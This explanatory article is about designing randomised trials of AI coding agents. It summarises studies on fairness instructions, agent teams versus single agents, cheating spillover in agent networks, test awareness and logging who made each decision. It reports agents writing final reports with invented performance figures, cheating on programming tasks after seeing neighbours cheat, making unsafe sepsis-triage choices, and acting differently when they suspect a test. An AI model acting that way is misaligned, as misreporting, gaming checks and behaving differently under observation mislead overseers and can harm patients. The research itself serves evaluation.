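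The researchers tested the finished models on 656 other images, balanced between light and dark skin. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model rates a random malignant image as more suspicious than a random benign one, so 50% is no better than guessing. They measured fairness by the difference between the highest and lowest AUC among the skin-tone groups.

The more specific instructions did not reduce this gap. For the darkest skin, the models' AUC was often close to 50%, meaning they often could not tell malignant from benign lesions. Reweighting makes errors on a rare group count for more during training, but it adds no new images. The number of fairness steps was therefore a poor surrogate for fairness, and the researchers would have reported a large success for AIDE if they had used it as their primary outcome.

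A pipeline written by experts produced a much fairer model than any of the agents did. It used a cleaned version of the same data and chose the stage of training with the best balance between overall AUC and the gap. All the agents' models scored at least ten points lower in AUC than a panel of three dermatologists. AIDE did better than MLZero on both performance and fairness, although it used only about 6 million tokens (pieces of text), compared with MLZero's 86 million.

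The experiment covers one medical task, and seven runs per instruction are few when results vary this much. Both agents relied on OpenAI models from 2025, mainly GPT-4.1, so the results are a poor guide to what agents can do now. Because of a software bug, some AIDE runs never executed a working pipeline, but AIDE still wrote final reports with invented performance figures. With newer agents too, investigators should measure performance by running every model themselves, as they should with human teams.

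Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026), in *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, found a similar pattern with more models. They asked ten language models to write code for predictions such as creditworthiness, and the code used a given sensitive attribute, such as race or sex, about 88% of the time. The models usually left out irrelevant details such as a person's favourite colour. A general instruction to avoid bias didn't help. Prohibiting sensitive attributes and telling the model to reason step by step helped most. But the researchers did not train the prediction models, so they can't say whether the predictions became fairer.

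### One agent against a team of nine

Researchers can also randomise how agents work together. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all using the same model. They repeated each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models from Anthropic.

One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, so they had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even a program that caught 27 of them and treated nobody else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The other task was to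 build a news recommender, and most of the popular articles were misinformation.

Teams generally made less safe choices than single agents, so the researchers tried several remedies. In the "safety lead" remedy, the manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system and let that coder change any file. In the "safety specification" remedy, the manager wrote down the system's safety requirements before dividing up the work and shared them with every coder. The table shows the average improvement over an ordinary team, in percentage points.

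| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles that were not misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead closed the gap on the sepsis task but had almost no effect on average on the recommender. The combination was the most reliable remedy. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

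A safety lead might help only because the instructions mention safety, so the researchers also tested a comparator, a single agent with two extra sentences about its responsibility for safety. They aimed to bring teams into the range between single agents with and without those sentences, rather than simply to maximise the safety score, which a program could do by treating everybody.

Srinivasan and colleagues think teams did worse partly because of diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to someone else. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole system, noticed that sepsis cases were being missed, and tried to fix the problem. On the sepsis task, these three behaviours accounted for 76% of the safety lead's benefit but only 6% of the specification's. The specification seems to have worked by making each coder more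 cautious. The researchers point out that they did not assign these behaviours at random, so the percentages are not causal estimates. The language model also had access to each run's final result, which could have influenced what it recorded. On the recommender task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap between single agents and teams.

### Thirty runs are not thirty developers

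The averages hide large differences between the five models.

| Model | Sepsis: single agent's advantage over an ordinary team | Sepsis: effect of a safety lead | Recommender: effect of a safety lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 points | 78.9 points | 4.9 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 23.1 | 7.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | 37.6 | 7.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 15.9 | −0.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | −0.6 | −5.6 |

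Treating runs of the same model as independent participants is pseudoreplication, according to Lin. Thirty developers differ in training, habits and opinions, whereas 30 runs of Opus 4.7 are more like one developer doing the same task on 30 mornings with no memory of the earlier attempts.

On the sepsis task, a safety lead improved results by an average of 31 points across the five models. Counting every run as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about ±6 points, which is reasonable for these five models on this task. To predict the effect on another model, researchers have to treat the model as the unit of analysis. With only five models and effects that vary this much, the 95% confidence interval is then about −6 to 68 points.

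More runs would hardly narrow it. With *M* models and *R* runs of each model in each arm,

variance of the average effect = variance of the effect between models / *M* + 2 × variance between runs / (*M* × *R*)

Suppose the effect has a standard deviation of 30 points between models and results have a standard deviation of 27 points between runs, roughly as in the sepsis task. Five models with 30 runs each give a standard error of 13.8 points. Increasing the runs to 300 per model reduces it only to 13.5, while using ten models with 30 runs each reduces it to 9.7.

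Even that calculation assumes the models are a random sample of the ones people will use. All five came from one company, so they probably resemble each other more than models from different companies do. Lin advises researchers with fewer than about five models to describe their results without generalising.

In earlier experiments by Shen and colleagues, teams of Opus 4.1 agents were less ethical than single agents in all three settings tested. With Opus 4.5, the difference nearly disappeared in two of the settings, including a version of the sepsis task. Two GPT models did not show the same gap. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 showed large gaps in the later study, which organised its teams somewhat differently. Someone who had tested only Opus 4.5 on sepsis might have concluded that newer models had solved the problem.

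A company that uses one model may not need to generalise to other models. It can answer its question by running that model many times on the company's own tasks, and it should repeat the trial when it changes models.

### Agents that can see their neighbours' work

Agents that share files can affect each other, as members of human teams do. Vaid measured this spillover in 12 networks of 256 agents, all using the same OpenAI model. Each agent worked on a programming problem over five rounds and could see what six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

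The 42-point difference does not isolate the effect of a cheating neighbour, because Vaid did not randomly choose which agents would have one after the first round. Agents with a cheating neighbour may also have been working on a problem, or in a round, where cheating was more common anyway. The networks worked on two problems, and on one of them only the planted agents cheated. But in Vaid's smaller experiments, where the conditions set what each agent saw, a single accepted cheat raised the same model's cheating rate from 44% to 96%. Neighbours therefore influence each other, though how much depends on the task and model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat.

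Vaid also varied what the honest agents did. After three rounds, 30% of agents cheated in networks where the honest agents stayed silent and 12% where they posted warnings. There were 764 agents in each arm but only four networks, and the networks are the independent units.

Researchers can prevent spillover between agents more easily than between people, by giving each run its own copy of the code, instructions and shared notes. This design measures the tool's effect on an agent working in isolation. If the company's agents normally share a code base, the researchers should keep each group of agents together and randomise whole groups.

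### What might carry over to people

A trial on agents can cheaply suggest what to test on people, but people differ from agents in ways that affect the result, including their incentives. All seven AIDE runs that received a list of fairness techniques used one, but most human engineers in the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues did not follow the technical advice they received, although doing so could have improved their marks. Using a checklist takes an agent some computing time, but it may make a developer miss a deadline. Trials on agents will therefore probably overestimate how many people would use a tool.

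A human safety lead may also have less authority than the one in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment, which could rewrite any colleague's code. The other agents had no careers or reputations to defend, whereas a human lead may have to persuade a manager to delay a release. A company that appoints a lead without the power to delay releases is testing a different intervention. Still, psychologists first studied diffusion of responsibility in people, so a safety lead is a promising idea for a trial on human teams.

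People also learn, and ethics training is supposed to change what developers do months later. A trial that restarts every agent from scratch can't measure that effect. The nearest equivalent for agents is a file of standing instructions, which works only while someone keeps it in place but, unlike training, won't be forgotten over time.

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) reports an experiment in which people made advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. It found that interpersonal communication, as opposed to talk about the task, improved productivity in human teams, but in human-AI teams more of it was associated with lower productivity and worse advertisements.

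Knowing about a test can change an agent's behaviour, as it can a person's, and agents can often tell when they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and each company's newest model outscored its older ones.

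Agents may behave differently when they suspect a test, but they don't always. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, one model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. In another episode, a model concluded that it was probably in a test and considered refusing, but still carried out the unsafe instruction. Researchers can make the task more realistic by using real code and ordinary requests. They should not simply discard the runs in which an agent suspects a test, because an intervention such as a fairness checklist may itself make agents suspicious, and the remaining runs in the two arms would then no longer be comparable.

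### Recording who decided what

Many development teams now include both people and agents, so researchers who record only what the team did can misread a trial's result. Suppose the bank's toolkit doubles the number of releases that teams audit. These invented figures show where the extra audits came from.

| Audits per ten releases | Control teams | Toolkit teams |
|---|---|---|
| A developer asked for the audit and read the result | 3 | 3 |
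| An agent ran the audit unasked and a developer read the result | 1 | 2 |
| An agent ran the audit unasked and nobody read the result | 0 | 3 |
| **All audits** | **4** | **8** |

The toolkit has changed what the agents do but not how often developers ask for an audit. Nobody reads most of the extra audits, so they can't influence a person's decision to release the model.

To produce such a table, researchers should list the important decisions before the trial, such as which data to use, which characteristics to leave out, where to set the approval threshold and whether to release. For each decision, they should record who raised it, what the alternatives were, who chose, who approved the choice and which version of the code contains it. Approval should be recorded separately from choice because a developer who clicks "accept" on an agent's 2,000-line change may not have noticed that it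 drops a column.

Much of this can come from logs. *AgentLogs* (2026) describes a collection of logs from agents on GitHub that show the developer's request, each step the agent took and the outcome. But one decision may stretch over several sessions. *Soei* (2026) examined 45 real sessions with coding agents and found 24 pairs in which one session used another's work. A rule that linked sessions less than ten minutes apart found only six of these pairs. Each task should therefore keep the same identifier across sessions. Researchers also need to protect the logs, because 16 of the 45 sessions contained what looked like passwords or access keys.

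Researchers should trace decisions back from the released model rather than count everything an agent wrote. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study by Baumann and colleagues of 6,000 sessions, in which only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final version. If an agent wrote a fairness check that a developer later deleted, the deletion is the decision that matters.

Logs can't show whether a developer understood a decision. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) notes that time spent viewing code doesn't reveal why developers read it or whether they understood it. Researchers could ask developers in both arms to explain a random sample of decisions after the model's release, when the questions can no longer affect it.

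A more thorough method is to have people and agents record decisions as they make them. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a tool that asks programmers design questions, keeps the answers in an editable list and links each one to the code. Its designers built it because developers often hand decisions to agents without realising. In a trial, however, the questions could make control teams more careful too. If both arms used such a tool, the trial would estimate what the fairness toolkit adds for teams that already record their decisions.

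Records show who made a decision but not what caused it. For example, a developer may ask for an audit after seeing an agent run one. Researchers can separate the effect of training developers from the effect of instructing agents by randomising the two independently. Some teams would get training for their developers, some would get an audit checklist in their agents' instructions, some would get both, and some would get neither. Suppose teams with neither audit four of every ten releases, teams with only the training audit six, and teams with the checklist audit eight whether or not they also get the training. The training then adds two audits per ten releases, but only in teams without the checklist. If teams with the checklist later switch to agents that don't follow it, the training could become useful again.
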